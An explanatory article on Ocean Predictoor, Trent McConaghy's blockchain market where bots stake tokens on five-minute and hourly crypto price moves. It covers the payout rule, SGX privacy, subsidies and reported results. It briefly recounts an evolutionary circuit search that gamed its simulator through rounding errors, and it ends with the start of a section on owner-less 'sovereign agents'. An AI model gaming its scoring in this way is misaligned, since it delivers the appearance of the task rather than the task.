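# Ocean Predictoor: Trent McConaghy's market for AI price predictions

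## What Ocean Predictoor is and why McConaghy built it

Ocean Predictoor is a blockchain application where people bet, mostly through bots, on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall in the next five minutes or the next hour. The application combines the bets into a single prediction and sells it to traders. Bettors earn money if they are right and lose their stake if they are wrong. Ocean Protocol, a project that makes software for buying and selling data, launched Predictoor in the autumn of 2023 under its co-founder Trent McConaghy.

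McConaghy had spent most of his career on AI for chip design. He began AI research at the Canadian defence department in 1997, according to CoinDesk's conference profile *Trent McConaghy*, and then worked on two start-ups that made circuit design software. Synopsys bought the first, ADA, in 2004, and Siemens bought the second, Solido, in 2017. McConaghy wrote in his profile for the conference organiser KuppingerCole that most modern chip designs now use Solido's software.

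McConaghy's doctorate at KU Leuven was on programs that invent analogue circuits by evolutionary search, generating many candidate designs, keeping the best and varying them. About a year after Predictoor's launch, he recalled on the Mindplex Podcast that the search kept producing designs that scored perfectly in the circuit simulator by exploiting flaws such as rounding errors, but were garbage as circuits. Each constraint he added led to designs that got round it. He solved this by limiting the search to combinations of about 30 standard building blocks that were bound to make a sensible circuit. McConaghy did not connect this experience with Predictoor, but it is relevant because people who pay for a score get whatever raises it, which may not be what they wanted.

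He and Bruce Pon founded Ocean Protocol in 2017 because they believed that a handful of organisations control too much of the world's data and AI. Its main product is a set of tools that let anyone sell access to data without a central marketplace. Ocean belonged to an alliance of AI token projects from March 2024 until it abruptly left in October 2025, as The Block reported in *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

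A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. A token is a unit of value on the ledger that holders can send to one another or sell for ordinary money. Ocean's token is called OCEAN. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that holds tokens and pays them out by fixed rules, without anyone's approval. Staking means putting tokens at risk in such a contract. In Predictoor, a person or bot that submits predictions is called a "predictoor" (the double o comes from decentralised finance slang) and stakes tokens on "up" or "down". If the prediction is wrong, the contract takes the stake and shares it among those who were right, which Ocean calls slashing.

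### The case for making forecasters pay

McConaghy grew up on a pig and grain farm. At seeding and harvest time, he said on the Mindplex Podcast, his father hushed the family every hour so they could hear the weather report on the radio. If rain was coming, the tractors had to leave the field before they got stuck in the mud, which would delay the work by days. A crop planted late might not be harvested before the snow came. The farm's profit therefore depended on the forecaster, who was often wrong and was paid the same whether or not the forecast was right.

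In his launch talk, *Introducing Prediction Feeds*, McConaghy applied the same complaint to sea-level forecasts for Miami. He argued that the city will be under water and that only the timing is uncertain. Earlier forecasts had been too optimistic because they left out the rapid melting of ice sheets and glaciers, and Arctic sea ice had melted far faster than climate models predicted. Home builders and mortgage lenders need more accurate forecasts. So do people in agriculture, logistics, energy and the financial markets, where a good forecast is worth a lot of money because it informs expensive decisions. But accuracy is hard, and forecasters lose nothing when they are wrong. McConaghy's remedy is to have them earn money for correct predictions and lose money for incorrect ones, which should make their forecasts more accurate.

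That last step depends on both effort and selection. Forecasters with money at stake have a reason to look for better data and build better models. Selection then removes the weaker forecasters. McConaghy imagined up to 10,000 people, each with their own study of the weather and their own machine-learning model, with the bad ones losing money and dropping out while the good ones make money and stay. Ocean Protocol also appeals to selection in its *Pdr FAQ*, where it calls the system a perpetual data-science competition, open to the whole world, and expects it to do much better than any single in-house team.

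The argument from selection seems stronger than the argument from effort, provided that there are enough outcomes to tell skill from luck and that the losers really do lose money. The argument from effort is weaker than the farm story suggests. Weather forecasters may not lose money on a wet harvest, but meteorologists have long scored their forecasts against what happened, and they have jobs and reputations to protect. By McConaghy's own account, the Miami forecasts failed because the models lacked a physical process. Modellers with money at risk might have looked for it sooner, or they might not. Staking works best when the outcome comes soon and nobody can dispute it, so it is least usable for climate, where the argument for it is most stirring. A stake on the sea level in 2100 would stay in its contract for most of a century before anyone learned whether to slash it.

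Staking gives forecasters a reason to reveal what they know or could find out, but it can't create information. If a price's movement over the next five minutes is close to random, staking mostly rewards luck.

Stakes also serve as a measure of confidence. Ocean Protocol advises traders to judge a prediction by how much OCEAN people have staked on each side. It overstates the case when it says nobody can game this measure because OCEAN is scarce. Scarcity makes manipulation expensive, but someone with a large enough position at an exchange might still find it worthwhile. A rich predictoor with a bad model can also outweigh someone with a good model but less money, at least until the losses mount up.

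McConaghy also had a commercial reason. Ocean had been building data marketplaces since 2017, and Brave New Coin's *Predictoor*, a summary of a launch-period podcast with him, describes a core team split into three groups, each testing a different idea for winning users. One of the ideas was Predictoor, by McConaghy's account the first real attempt to build an application on Ocean's own technology. He thought that predictions sit at the end of a supply chain, so if people will pay for them, somebody will pay for the data and models that go into them. His team considered building the earlier links too, until a co-founder of the blockchain company NEAR, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models, persuaded him to keep to predictions and let the earlier links develop on their own. In his Foresight Institute profile, *Trent McConaghy*, he calls predictions "the most valuable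 data". The profile also gives his long-term aim as keeping a role for humanity in an increasingly autonomous world through bci/acc, his proposal to speed up brain-computer interfaces.

### Prediction feeds and prediction markets

People also put money behind their forecasts in prediction markets. McConaghy raised this objection himself in an appendix to his launch talk, and answered that prediction markets are for one-off questions, such as whether Biden would win in 2024. He wanted a prediction feed, a continuing series of forecasts of the same quantity, such as whether bitcoin will rise in each five-minute period.

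This difference in machinery is small. The data-streaming project Streamr built a demonstration in which players repeatedly bet ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, on whether its dollar price would rise or fall over five minutes. A smart contract held the bets, and Streamr called the game a real-time prediction market. The demonstration took its prices from GDAX, an exchange that Coinbase renamed in 2018, so it is about five years older than Predictoor. Ocean itself ran a weekly contest of one-off predictions until November 2023, according to Ocean Protocol's *Data Farming*. On the Mindplex Podcast, Ben Goertzel, head of the AI project SingularityNET, suggested that AI agents could use the same game to choose between two ways of solving a problem. McConaghy agreed that Predictoor could settle one-off questions. He said his team had chosen time series because the same game is easy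 to copy and paste every five minutes.

The idea of a feed also predates Ocean Predictoor. *Self Organizing Supply Chains for Micro-Prediction* (2019) defines "micro-predictions" as streams of many repeated predictions of the same type, distinguishes them from forecasts of elections or next year's GDP, and treats such a stream as an economic good. Microprediction, an open platform along the same lines, lets anyone publish a stream of live data for competing algorithms to predict, with rewards for the good ones.

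Repetition does matter for the accountability argument, though, because nobody can tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one by a single election result. A five-minute feed gives 288 results a day, so within weeks a predictoor has a record of thousands of predictions, which provides a basis for selecting the better forecasters. The pace also explains why predictoors use bots. With ten five-minute feeds and ten hourly ones, a predictoor covering all of them would have to submit 3,120 predictions a day. Ocean Protocol says a person could submit predictions by hand but warns that making decent money takes hundreds or thousands of submissions.

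A more important difference, which Ocean emphasizes less, is who can see the forecast. In a prediction market, people trade shares in an outcome, and the share price serves as a public estimate of its probability. *Prediction markets*, an explainer on ethereum.org, counts this as a benefit because even onlookers get data that would otherwise be unavailable. Onlookers pay nothing, so bettors can only win money from one another, which is why Epicenter's *Numerai & Predictoor*, the notes to a podcast with McConaghy, calls such markets generally zero-sum. Predictoor shows the combined prediction only to subscribers. It runs on Oasis Sapphire because contracts on that blockchain can keep their data secret. Subscriptions bring in money from outside the group of predictoors, so the group as a whole can profit as long as someone wants to subscribe.

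Seen this way, Predictoor resembles a data vendor that pays its suppliers by a betting rule. Ocean Protocol's own comparisons support this view. It compares Predictoor to Chainlink, which supplies blockchains with current prices rather than predictions of future ones, and to Numerai, a hedge fund that also gathers predictions from a crowd but trades on the combined prediction instead of selling it, as Predictoor does.

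Predictoor does not offer a general tool for turning any time series into a market. *Automated prediction markets*, a post from February 2025, sixteen months after Predictoor went live, still found no tools that let forecasters build a continually rolling futures contract on an arbitrary time series. Ocean did publish its code for reuse and invited developers to set up feeds in other fields, but a feed of up-or-down predictions is not a contract that people can hold, hedge and resell.

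### Why it began with crypto prices

McConaghy says he started with crypto prices, such as bitcoin's, because it is hard to make money from weather predictions at the beginning, whereas crypto traders are obvious customers for price forecasts. Crypto prices also suit the mechanism because exchanges publish them continuously. The contract can therefore settle each bet within minutes, and a newcomer's bot can learn from past prices.

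Prices are still an odd stand-in for weather, because a price may move as soon as traders act on a prediction, while rain does not respond to the forecast. A predictoor who knows that bitcoin will rise can also simply buy bitcoin, whereas a farmer who knows that it will rain still has to sell grain to profit from it. Somebody with a good model and little capital might have reason to sell predictions instead, since a small stake and a share of the subscriptions could bring in more than trading on a small account. It is harder to see why those with capital would sell their predictions when they could trade on them, as Numerai decided to do. Because of these differences, success or failure with five-minute prices would be weak evidence about how well the market would predict rainfall or electricity demand.

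McConaghy meant crypto to be only the start. In his launch talk, he set a goal of more than 10,000 feeds, open to predictoors anywhere, and he repeated the number in a later talk, *Towards Sovereign General Intelligences*. On the Mindplex Podcast, he described having seven feeds, for temperature, humidity, air pressure and so on, for each of the Earth's about 500 million square kilometres of surface, or 3.5 billion feeds in total. He said a predictoor would want one very large model of the planet's weather rather than 3.5 billion separate models, and he thought it would count as superintelligent in its own way.

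The first version had only ten feeds, one for each of the ten largest cryptocurrencies other than stablecoins (coins pegged to a currency such as the dollar). All ten carried predictions for five minutes ahead and used prices from the exchange Binance. Ocean opened Predictoor on a test network, where the tokens are play money, on 12 September 2023, with a blog post called "Meet Predictoor" that Ocean Protocol's *Pdr Resources* lists as the original article. The technology partner Oasis announced a live launch for 3 October, but Ocean Protocol's *Parameters* gives 10 October as the date the contracts went live and lists a second set of ten feeds, with predictions for an hour ahead. On 9 November Ocean began to subsidise predictoors, mainly by buying their feeds, under a programme called Predictoor Data Farming. Ocean later switched the programme's rewards from OCEAN to USDC, a dollar stablecoin.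 Ocean Protocol's *Predictoor DF*, which describes the programme after that change, still lists 20 feeds.

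## How a prediction is made, staked and paid for

Predictoor divides time into epochs, which last five minutes on some feeds and an hour on the others. Each prediction runs through three epochs. On the five-minute ether feed, for example, these might start at 12:00, 12:05 and 12:10. In the first epoch, predictoors submit "up" or "down" with a stake. In the second, subscribers see the combined prediction and trade on it. In the third, the contract receives the result and pays those who were right.

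### From submission to settlement

In his launch talk, McConaghy labels these epochs t, t+1 and t+2. Predictoors predict whether the price in epoch t+2 will be higher than it was one epoch earlier. They can submit their answer well in advance, but the blockchain must confirm it by the last block of epoch t. A later submission falls into the next epoch, and the contract rejects it. The bot keeps its stake but loses the transaction fee.

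Running the model, building the transaction and waiting for the network all take time, so an early version of Ocean's template bot started work five blocks before the epoch ended, which is a minute if a block takes 12 seconds. The operator could change this setting. A later start gives the model fresher prices, which matter when the forecast is for only five minutes ahead, but makes a missed deadline more likely.

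Once submissions close, subscribers can see the combined prediction and how much OCEAN is staked on it. In the simplest strategy McConaghy describes, a trader's bot buys if the prediction is "up", sells if it is "down", and closes the position five minutes later.

To settle the bets, the contract relies on a program that McConaghy calls the "trueval agent" (for "true value"), which fetches the price from the exchange and reports "up" or "down". Ocean Protocol lists this program among the bots that its foundation runs. Predictoor is non-custodial, as McConaghy says, meaning that no company holds the users' tokens, but the foundation's reports still determine who gets them. Anyone can compare the reports with Binance's published prices, so a false one would be easy to spot, though perhaps only after the contract had paid the wrong side.

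### The payout rule

Correct predictoors get their stakes back and share both the slashed stakes and the money from selling the feed, in proportion to how much each of them staked. A correct predictoor with stake s receives

s + (s/C) × (W + R)

where C is the total stake on the correct side, W is the total stake on the wrong side and R is the revenue from feed sales for that epoch, after fees.

Suppose A stakes 40 OCEAN on "up", B stakes 20 on "up", D stakes 40 on "down", and R is 1. If the price rises, C is 60 and W is 40, so A and B get their stakes back plus 41/60, or about 0.68, OCEAN for each OCEAN they staked.

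| Predictoor | Stake | Receives if price rises | Gain or loss | Receives if price falls | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 on "up" | 67.33 | +27.33 | 0 | −40 |
| B | 20 on "up" | 33.67 | +13.67 | 0 | −20 |
| D | 40 on "down" | 0 | −40 | 101 | +61 |
| Total | 100 | 101 | +1 | 101 | +1 |

D can win more than A with the same stake because fewer people are on D's side. Racetracks use the same system, called pool or parimutuel betting, in which the bettors' own money sets the odds.

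The odds determine how sure a bot has to be. Suppose that another predictoor considers adding a very small stake to "up" and believes that the price will rise with probability p. Each OCEAN gains 41/60 with probability p and is lost with probability 1 − p. The bet breaks even when

p × 41/60 = 1 − p

which gives p = 60/101, or about 59%. In general, the break-even probability is C/(C + W + R), with C as the total on the side that the bot is considering. The same sum for "down" gives 40/101, or about 40%.

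So a bot that gives "up" a 55% chance should bet on "down" here, even though it thinks a rise is more likely. With a 45% chance of being right, it would gain about 14% of its stake on average, whereas a bet on "up" would lose about 7%. To make money, a bot has to beat the crowd's odds, not just a coin toss.

This calculation holds only for a small stake, because a large one moves the odds. Someone who put 60 OCEAN on "up" in this pool would double the total on that side and need to be right about 75% of the time to break even. A predictoor also can't see the pool before betting, so it has to guess the odds from earlier epochs, perhaps by subscribing to the feed it predicts.

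Ocean Protocol contrasts Predictoor with Numerai Signals, a Numerai service that pays people according to how original their signals are. Predictoor pays only for accuracy, but it indirectly rewards being different. A correct prediction earns a lot if few others made it, but very little if everyone else did too, because there are then few losers to collect from.

### What predictoors can earn as a group

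The totals in the table are the same whichever way the price goes. The predictoors put in 100 OCEAN and get back 101, and the extra 1 is the revenue from feed sales. The group's gain equals that revenue for any set of stakes, as long as somebody is right, because the winners receive C + W + R in total and all the predictoors staked C + W. Slashing only moves money from one predictoor to another. As a group, predictoors can earn only what the feed sales bring in, less their transaction costs.

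If the crowd's odds are right, every stake earns the same return on average (1% in the example), whether it is on "up" or "down" and regardless of its owner's skill. A skilled predictoor earns more only when the crowd's odds are wrong, and the extra comes from other predictoors. If the losers quit, as McConaghy's argument from selection requires, the winners lose that source of income and depend more on subscribers.

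At launch, Ocean Protocol charged 3 OCEAN for a 24-hour subscription to one of its 20 feeds. That was about 80 cents, at the rate of about 27 cents per OCEAN implied by Ocean's launch figures.

According to the price list, subscribers paid a base price of about 2.498 OCEAN, plus a 20% fee for the Ocean Protocol Foundation and a 0.1% fee on the token swap. The base price was 83% of the total, which suggests that predictoors received slightly more than the 80% of sales that Ocean says went to them.

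The contract spreads the revenue from each subscription evenly over the epochs it covers, so one subscriber adds less than 0.009 OCEAN to each of a day's 288 five-minute epochs. Reaching the R of 1 in the example would take about 115 subscribers. An hourly feed cost the same per day but has only 24 epochs, so about ten subscribers would be enough. Even with 100 subscribers, a feed would have brought in about 68 dollars a day for all its predictoors combined.

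The two bitcoin feeds were free, so predictoors there earned nothing from traders and, apart from any subsidy, could only win one another's stakes. The free feeds were presumably a sample to attract customers, but the lack of sales revenue gave good forecasters less reason to predict the best-known coin.

Predictoors also paid transaction fees in ROSE, the token of the Oasis network. They submitted so many predictions a day that even small fees could add up to more than a small stake earned. Ocean's software later let a bot send many predictions in one transaction.

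These terms no longer apply. Ocean Protocol says its OCEAN token has not been intended for staking or payment since the project left the alliance of AI token projects.

### Keeping predictions secret

Every computer in an ordinary blockchain network holds a copy of each contract's data, and anyone can read it. If Predictoor's submissions were public like this, traders could add them up themselves and would have no reason to subscribe, so R would be zero. Predictoors could also wait for someone with a good record to submit and then copy the prediction. If a copycat matched A's stake of 40 OCEAN in the example, A's gain from a rise would drop from 27.33 to 16.40.

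Predictoor needs to combine the predictions without revealing them, and then show the result only to those who have paid. McConaghy therefore lists three things to keep private: the submissions, the computation that combines them and the combined prediction. Predictoors could stop the copying more simply by publishing their predictions in scrambled form and unscrambling them after the deadline, but then everyone would see them and there would be nothing left to sell.

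McConaghy's team tried several privacy technologies and chose Oasis Sapphire. Oasis quotes him as saying that Sapphire was the only privacy-preserving chain in production that could run contracts written for Ethereum. Developers can make each part of a Sapphire contract public or confidential and use the usual Ethereum programming tools.

Sapphire relies on SGX, a security feature of some Intel processors. SGX seals off part of the computer's memory, called an enclave, so that neither other programs nor the computer's owner can read it. A predictoor's bot encrypts its submission before sending it. The submission is decrypted only inside an enclave, where the contract adds it to the totals for that epoch. The totals go back to the blockchain in encrypted form. When somebody requests the combined prediction, the contract checks that they have a subscription before returning it. Separate computers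 manage the encryption keys, so the machines that run the contracts do not control them.

McConaghy says an attacker would need to break the enclave, so users have to trust Intel's design. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from SGX enclaves on the processors of the time, and Intel had to issue fixes. Someone who did this to Predictoor could trade on the predictions without paying, or copy the best predictoors before the deadline. Such an attack might also be hard to notice, because reading a secret doesn't change the ledger.

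Sapphire also can't stop a subscriber from passing the prediction on. A five-minute prediction loses its value quickly, which makes resale awkward for people, but a bot could forward it to a hundred others within a second. Keeping predictions secret also doesn't ensure that the reported price is true, so users have to trust the foundation to report it correctly, as well as trusting Intel for privacy.

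### Running a bot

Ocean publishes free software called pdr-backend for people who want to take part. It has separate commands for simulating a strategy, running a predictoor bot and running a trader bot. Users put their settings in a single file, except for the private key that controls their tokens, which they enter separately. People can also write their own script or submit predictions by hand through a blockchain explorer, a website for viewing and sending transactions.

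An operator would normally start with a simulation on past prices. This estimates how often the model is right, but not what other predictoors would have staked, so the simulated profit depends on an assumption about their stakes. A model that is right 55% of the time looks profitable if the simulated pool is evenly split, and much less so if the other predictoors usually pick the same side as the model.

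The operator next chooses which feeds to predict and what model to use. The early template let operators limit their bot to certain coins, timescales, exchanges or publishers. It made random predictions, which operators were supposed to replace with better ones. A later version included a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of a rise. Ocean Protocol's starter guide uses past prices, and the company suggests adding data from other exchanges, blockchains, social media, GitHub, the news or the weather. Extra data may matter more than a more sophisticated model, because bots that start from the same template and the same Binance prices will tend to agree, and operators win little by agreeing with the majority.

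The operator then has to decide how much to stake. In the early template, the model gave a confidence between 1 and 100%, and the bot staked that percentage of a maximum set by the operator. A later version could bet on both sides at once, in proportion to the model's probabilities. With 100 OCEAN and a 55% chance of a rise, it would put 55 on "up" and 45 on "down". This bot never loses its whole stake on a single prediction, but its average gain is smaller. If its estimate is right and its stake is small relative to the pool, it earns about 2% on average in the example above, compared with 14% for betting everything on "down".

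The same version offered an even simpler option that requires no forecast, which was to stake half on each side every time. If the rest of the pool is evenly split, the bot gets its money back whatever happens, plus a share of the feed sales. This is a weakness in the design, because subscribers' money then goes to people who tell them nothing. It also pulls the prediction towards 50%. If bots added 100 OCEAN in this way to the pool in the example, the share on "up" would fall from 60% to 55%, although nobody had learned anything new about the price.

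Operators can first try this on Ocean's test network. To run the bot for real, they need OCEAN for stakes and ROSE for transaction fees. Predictoor Bot Runner's *How it works*, the guide to a third-party setup tool, recommends starting with low stakes and a separate wallet with limited funds. It suggests a budget of 10 to 50 ROSE, depending on how often the bot predicts.

Operators also have to claim their payouts, and the money is tied up until they do. A bot that stakes 40 OCEAN on every epoch of a five-minute feed and claims once a day needs about 11,500 OCEAN, or roughly 3,100 dollars at the launch rate.

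A bot can lose money even when its software works. Its model may be less accurate than the crowd's odds, its stake may be too big for the pool, or its fees may exceed its gains. It can also stop earning because it runs out of ROSE or keeps missing the deadline. Technical failures show up quickly in the logs, but a bad model is harder to recognise. With 288 predictions a day, a bot that guesses at random will be right 44% to 56% of the time on most days, so one good or bad day is weak evidence of the model's quality.

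## How to judge the reported results

Ocean and its partner Oasis have mostly presented Predictoor's results as dollar volume, which was $23 million a month in spring 2024 and totaled $2 billion by mid-2025. High volume means that bots were betting a lot. Judging whether the market worked also requires knowing who paid for the predictions, how often they were right and whether traders made money from them, but far fewer figures are available on these questions.

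### The claims

The earliest figures are in an undated announcement by Oasis (2024). Oasis wrote that Predictoor had launched six months before, so the announcement is probably from March or April. Oasis reported more than 4.5 million transactions since the launch and more than $23 million in volume over the previous 30 days. Oasis was not a neutral source, because it was announcing a swap in which the Ocean and Oasis foundations each took $250,000 of the other's tokens.

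McConaghy (2024) reported "millions in daily volume" for Predictoor in *Zero to Millions in Months*, a talk at the Ethereum conference EthCC on 10 July. That autumn he said on the Mindplex Podcast that volume was about $100 million a month and growing exponentially. In its half-year update, Ocean Protocol (2025) announced $2 billion in total volume and said some trading bots were "finally turning profitable".

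These figures are consistent only if volume kept rising. If each of the first six months had matched the spring figure and each of the next six the autumn figure, the total after a year would have been about $740 million, which leaves roughly $150 million a month for the period up to the half-year update. That is possible, given the growth McConaghy described. Own Your Mind's *Ocean Protocol*, an anonymous profile from April 2026, gives a much higher peak secondhand, attributing to Ocean a record of $20.5 million in one day. The profile doesn't date the record, but it probably came after spring 2024, when volume for a whole month was only slightly higher.

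### What counts as volume

None of these statements defines volume. The best guess is that it means stakes, perhaps with payouts added. It can hardly mean sales of the feeds, because at the launch price, $100 million a month would have required about 230,000 people to subscribe to all 18 paid feeds every day. It probably doesn't mean the trades that subscribers made with the predictions either, because those took place at exchanges where Ocean couldn't see them.

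If so, the headline figure is a poor measure of how much money people committed, because a bot can stake the same tokens again and again. The 20 feeds run through a total of 3,120 epochs a day, so $100 million a month comes to about $1,070 per epoch across all bots. A bot that claims its payout at once has its stake tied up for at most three epochs, so bots doing this could have produced the whole $100 million with about $64,000. If they claimed only once a day, they would have needed about $3.3 million. The true amount probably lies between these.

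The transaction count suggests that the crowd was much smaller than the 10,000 forecasters McConaghy imagined for the weather. Over six months, 4.5 million transactions is about 25,000 a day, or eight per epoch. Some of these must have been payout claims, subscriptions and Ocean's own price reports. Unless many bots were already packing several predictions into one transaction, the average feed had fewer than eight bots predicting it, and one person can run several bots.

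Transactions also grew more slowly than volume. Oasis (2025) reported that the whole Sapphire blockchain averaged 36,283 transactions a day in February 2025. Even if all of them came from Predictoor, that was less than one and a half times Predictoor's daily average in its first six months, but monthly volume had more than quadrupled between spring and autumn 2024. Most of the growth in volume therefore came from more money per transaction, because bots either raised their stakes or sent their predictions in bigger batches.

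In 2025, DefiLlama's *Oasis Sapphire*, a page of statistics on the blockchain's financial applications, showed $7.26 million held in all the applications it tracked and $14,022 in trading on their exchanges over 24 hours. DefiLlama may not have counted Predictoor's stakes, so these figures don't contradict Ocean's total. But with so little activity recorded on the blockchain, the $5 million a day more likely came from a modest sum turning over quickly than from a large number of new customers.

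### Who bought the feeds

As a group, predictoors can earn only what the feeds bring in. From 9 November 2023, much of that money came from Ocean itself, through Predictoor Data Farming. Ocean's "DF buyer" bot bought subscriptions every day with a seventh of the weekly budget and, according to Ocean Protocol, spent the same amount on each feed.

McConaghy's launch talk gave the budget as 37,000 OCEAN a week, then worth about $10,000. Ocean Protocol's *Predictoor DF Overview* gives 37,500 for 2024. Spread over 20 feeds, the 2024 figure is about 268 OCEAN per feed per day, as much as 89 ordinary subscribers would have paid. If the bot paid the usual fees, about a sixth of the money went back to the Ocean Protocol Foundation, and the rest came to about 0.77 OCEAN per five-minute epoch or 9.3 per hourly epoch.

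Oasis added a second subsidy, setting aside 800,000 ROSE for the last two months of 2023 and then promising 20,000 ROSE a week for all of 2024. Predictoors received ROSE in proportion to their net earnings, so this subsidy favoured bots that were right more often.

The buyer bot bought the same amount whether the combined predictions were good or bad, so predictoors as a group were paid either way, though each one still had to be right to get a share. This resembles McConaghy's own complaint about the weather forecaster on the farm. The guaranteed sum each epoch also made it more attractive to bet half on each side.

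The subsidy also gave bots a reason to raise their stakes. Correct predictoors share the sales revenue in proportion to their stakes, so a small bot that doubles its stake roughly doubles its share. If every bot does this, volume doubles but each bot's share of the subsidy stays the same. The subsidy of $10,000 a week was large relative to the $64,000 of capital, though tiny relative to the $100 million in monthly volume. Some of the growth in volume may therefore have come from bots competing for a fixed sum, without any new subscribers.

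Ocean's totals don't separate the bot's purchases from everyone else's, which makes it harder to tell how much other customers bought. Replacing the subsidy would have taken nearly 1,800 paid subscriptions a day across the 20 feeds. The only user Ocean names in its half-year update is WT3, a trading agent built by Oasis, a partner rather than an independent customer.

McConaghy had a reason for paying first. In his EthCC talk, he described designing token systems by setting up the game, making it easy to play, adding incentives and only then optimizing. A two-sided market is hard to start because traders won't subscribe to a feed without good predictions, and nobody will predict for a feed without subscribers. As the first customer, Ocean could attract predictoors and learn from their activity what needed fixing.

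Subsidizing sales is a sensible way to start, and plenty of companies have done something similar. But purchases made regardless of quality don't show whether the product has become good enough to sell. The plan works if outside sales grow as the subsidy shrinks. Ocean has reported only volume, which can grow even if outside sales don't.

Polymarket, a large prediction market, also subsidizes activity. The Defiant's *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (2026) reports that Polymarket offered $500 a day to people who provide liquidity (standing offers to buy and sell) in a range of up-or-down markets on stocks. Unlike Ocean's bot, which was itself the source of demand, this subsidy only makes trading easier. Other people still have to want to trade, so it is still possible to see whether there is any demand.

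Predictoor is also much smaller than Polymarket. The blockchain data company Dune put Polymarket's notional volume at about $1.6 billion a week in 2026, so Predictoor's lifetime total equals about nine days of Polymarket trading. The comparison is rough, because notional volume counts each share at the dollar it might pay out rather than at its price, and Predictoor's figure probably counts recycled stakes. A bigger problem for Predictoor is that Polymarket now also has five-minute markets on crypto prices, where traders can see a crowd's odds on bitcoin's price over the next few minutes for free.

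### Accuracy and trading profit

Before the launch, McConaghy's team tested a trading strategy on Binance's bitcoin price, as he describes in his launch talk. The team trained a model on data from January 2021 to June 2023, then had it predict about 7,000 five-minute steps between 1 and 24 July 2023. The strategy was simply to buy when the model predicted "up" and sell when it predicted "down". The test allowed for slippage, the worse price a trader gets when an order uses up the best offers, but ignored trading fees.

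The test's 7,000 predictions were enough to detect a small advantage. A model that guesses at random would almost always score between 48.8% and 51.2%, so a score of 53% would be hard to explain by luck. But the test covered only one model, on one coin, in one month. It also took place before the market existed, so it doesn't show whether a crowd with money at stake predicts better than a single team, which was the point of building Predictoor.

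The missing fees matter more than any of this. Suppose a bot trades $1,000 at a time, the price typically moves by 0.1% in five minutes, and the exchange charges 0.1% for each purchase or sale. With 55% accuracy, the bot gains $1 on 55 trades out of 100 and loses $1 on the other 45, so it makes an average of 10 cents per trade before fees. But it pays $2 in fees on each trade, $1 to buy and $1 to sell, so it loses about $547 a day if it trades in every epoch. A benchmark that left out the fees would show the same bot making almost $29 a day, or nearly 3% of its capital.

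In general, the average return per trade is

(2p − 1) × m − f

where p is the accuracy, m is the average size of a price move and f is the cost of buying and selling, all as fractions of the amount traded. A trader breaks even when p = (1 + f/m)/2. Longer periods help, because prices move further while the fee stays the same. If price movements are close to random, the typical move grows with the square root of time, so an hourly move would be about three and a half times as large as a five-minute one.

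| Feed | Assumed average move | Accuracy needed if buying and selling costs 0.2% | Accuracy needed if it costs 0.04% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute | 0.1% | Impossible | 70% |
| Hourly | 0.35% | 79% | 56% |

With fees of 0.2%, even a perfect five-minute forecast loses money in this example. An hourly forecast with very low fees comes closest to being useful. These numbers are illustrative, and a trader could improve on them by, for example, acting only on the most confident predictions or keeping a position open while the prediction stays the same. But anyone who found a pattern worth more than the fees would be competing with professional firms that have faster connections and lower costs, and the firms' trading would tend to remove the pattern. The price of the feed was hardly an obstacle, since a day's subscription cost less than the fees on a single trade in the example.

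Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a feed is profitable either. The formula assumes that moves are equally large whether the prediction is right or wrong. A feed that is right only half the time could make money if it catches the big moves, and one that is right 60% of the time could lose money if it misses them. Predictoor pays as much for predicting a rise of 0.01% as for predicting one of 2%, although only the second is worth anything to a trader.

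Published accuracy figures are hard to find. Ocean Protocol's *Predictoor FAQ* answers a question about how accurate the predictions will become with "That's up to Predictoors to figure out!" *Monitor & Analyze Performance*, an unofficial guide for bot operators, recommends changing a bot's settings if its accuracy stays below 52% for several days. This is only a rule of thumb, but it suggests that its author considers 52% acceptable. At that accuracy, the average gain before fees would be 4 cents on a $1,000 trade.

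The guide also includes a query that returns an address's past predictions with their stakes, payouts and true outcomes, so operators can calculate their own accuracy. Ocean could presumably have published the same figure for each combined feed, and a good figure would have been a better advertisement than volume.

The closest thing to a profit figure is Ocean's remark in mid-2025 that some trading bots were "finally turning profitable". The word "finally" implies that trading on the feeds had mostly been unprofitable for the first year and a half. Ocean didn't say how many bots were profitable, over what period, at what rate of return, or whether the profits were after fees. With enough bots, a few will be ahead at any time by luck. In the same update, Ocean said its main goal for Predictoor in 2025 was to "make $ trading", so it evidently still considered profitable trading an unsolved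 problem.

### The end of the subsidy

In 2024, Ocean Protocol listed "Scaling up Predictoor DF rewards" as a possible next step, but the rewards later shrank. Coindar's *Ocean Protocol to Launch ASI Predictoor*, a notice online by September 2025, gives a weekly pool of 3,750 OCEAN, a tenth of the earlier amount. (Ocean added "ASI" to the name while it belonged to the alliance of AI token projects.) Ocean was still advertising the weekly rounds on its Telegram channel in July 2025. After leaving the alliance that October, it used the channel to promote computing services and data-labelling contests, and it did not mention Predictoor in its posts up to late January 2026.

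According to the FAQ, the reward was 500 USDC a month from 5 February 2026. Ocean's other documentation gives 100 USDC a week in one version and 500 a week in another. The monthly figure roughly matches 100 a week, so 500 a week is probably a mistake. At 100 USDC a week, the subsidy came to 71 cents per feed per day, less than one subscriber paid at launch.

Ocean Protocol now lists no active reward programmes and says it retired Predictoor Data Farming on 3 December 2026. That date can't be right, because the same sentence was already online in June. Somebody most likely swapped the day and the month, and the programme ended on 12 March 2026, which was a Thursday, the day Ocean's weekly rounds began. If so, the USDC version lasted five rounds and, at 100 USDC each, paid out $500 in total.

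It is unclear whether the feeds still run. Own Your Mind's profile lists a new release of the bot software in March 2026, so somebody was maintaining the code until about the time the subsidy seems to have ended. The contracts don't depend on the subsidy and can stay on the blockchain indefinitely, but they can't settle a bet unless Ocean's program keeps reporting prices. Even if it does, without outside subscribers predictoors would lose money as a group, because they still pay transaction fees.

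## From betting bots to agents that own their money

McConaghy sees Predictoor's bots as an early form of sovereign agents, his term for software that has no owner and keeps the money it earns. His talk *Towards Sovereign General Intelligences* starts with bots that make money for their owners and ends with software, cars, power grids and forests that own themselves. The slides have no date, but they point to Predictoor's website, so he probably gave the talk in autumn 2023 or later. He was already using the phrase "sovereign general intelligences" in 2023, in his talk *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*.

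### Taking away the owner

At the first stage, someone runs a predictoor or trader bot and keeps the profit. Predictoor reached this stage at launch.

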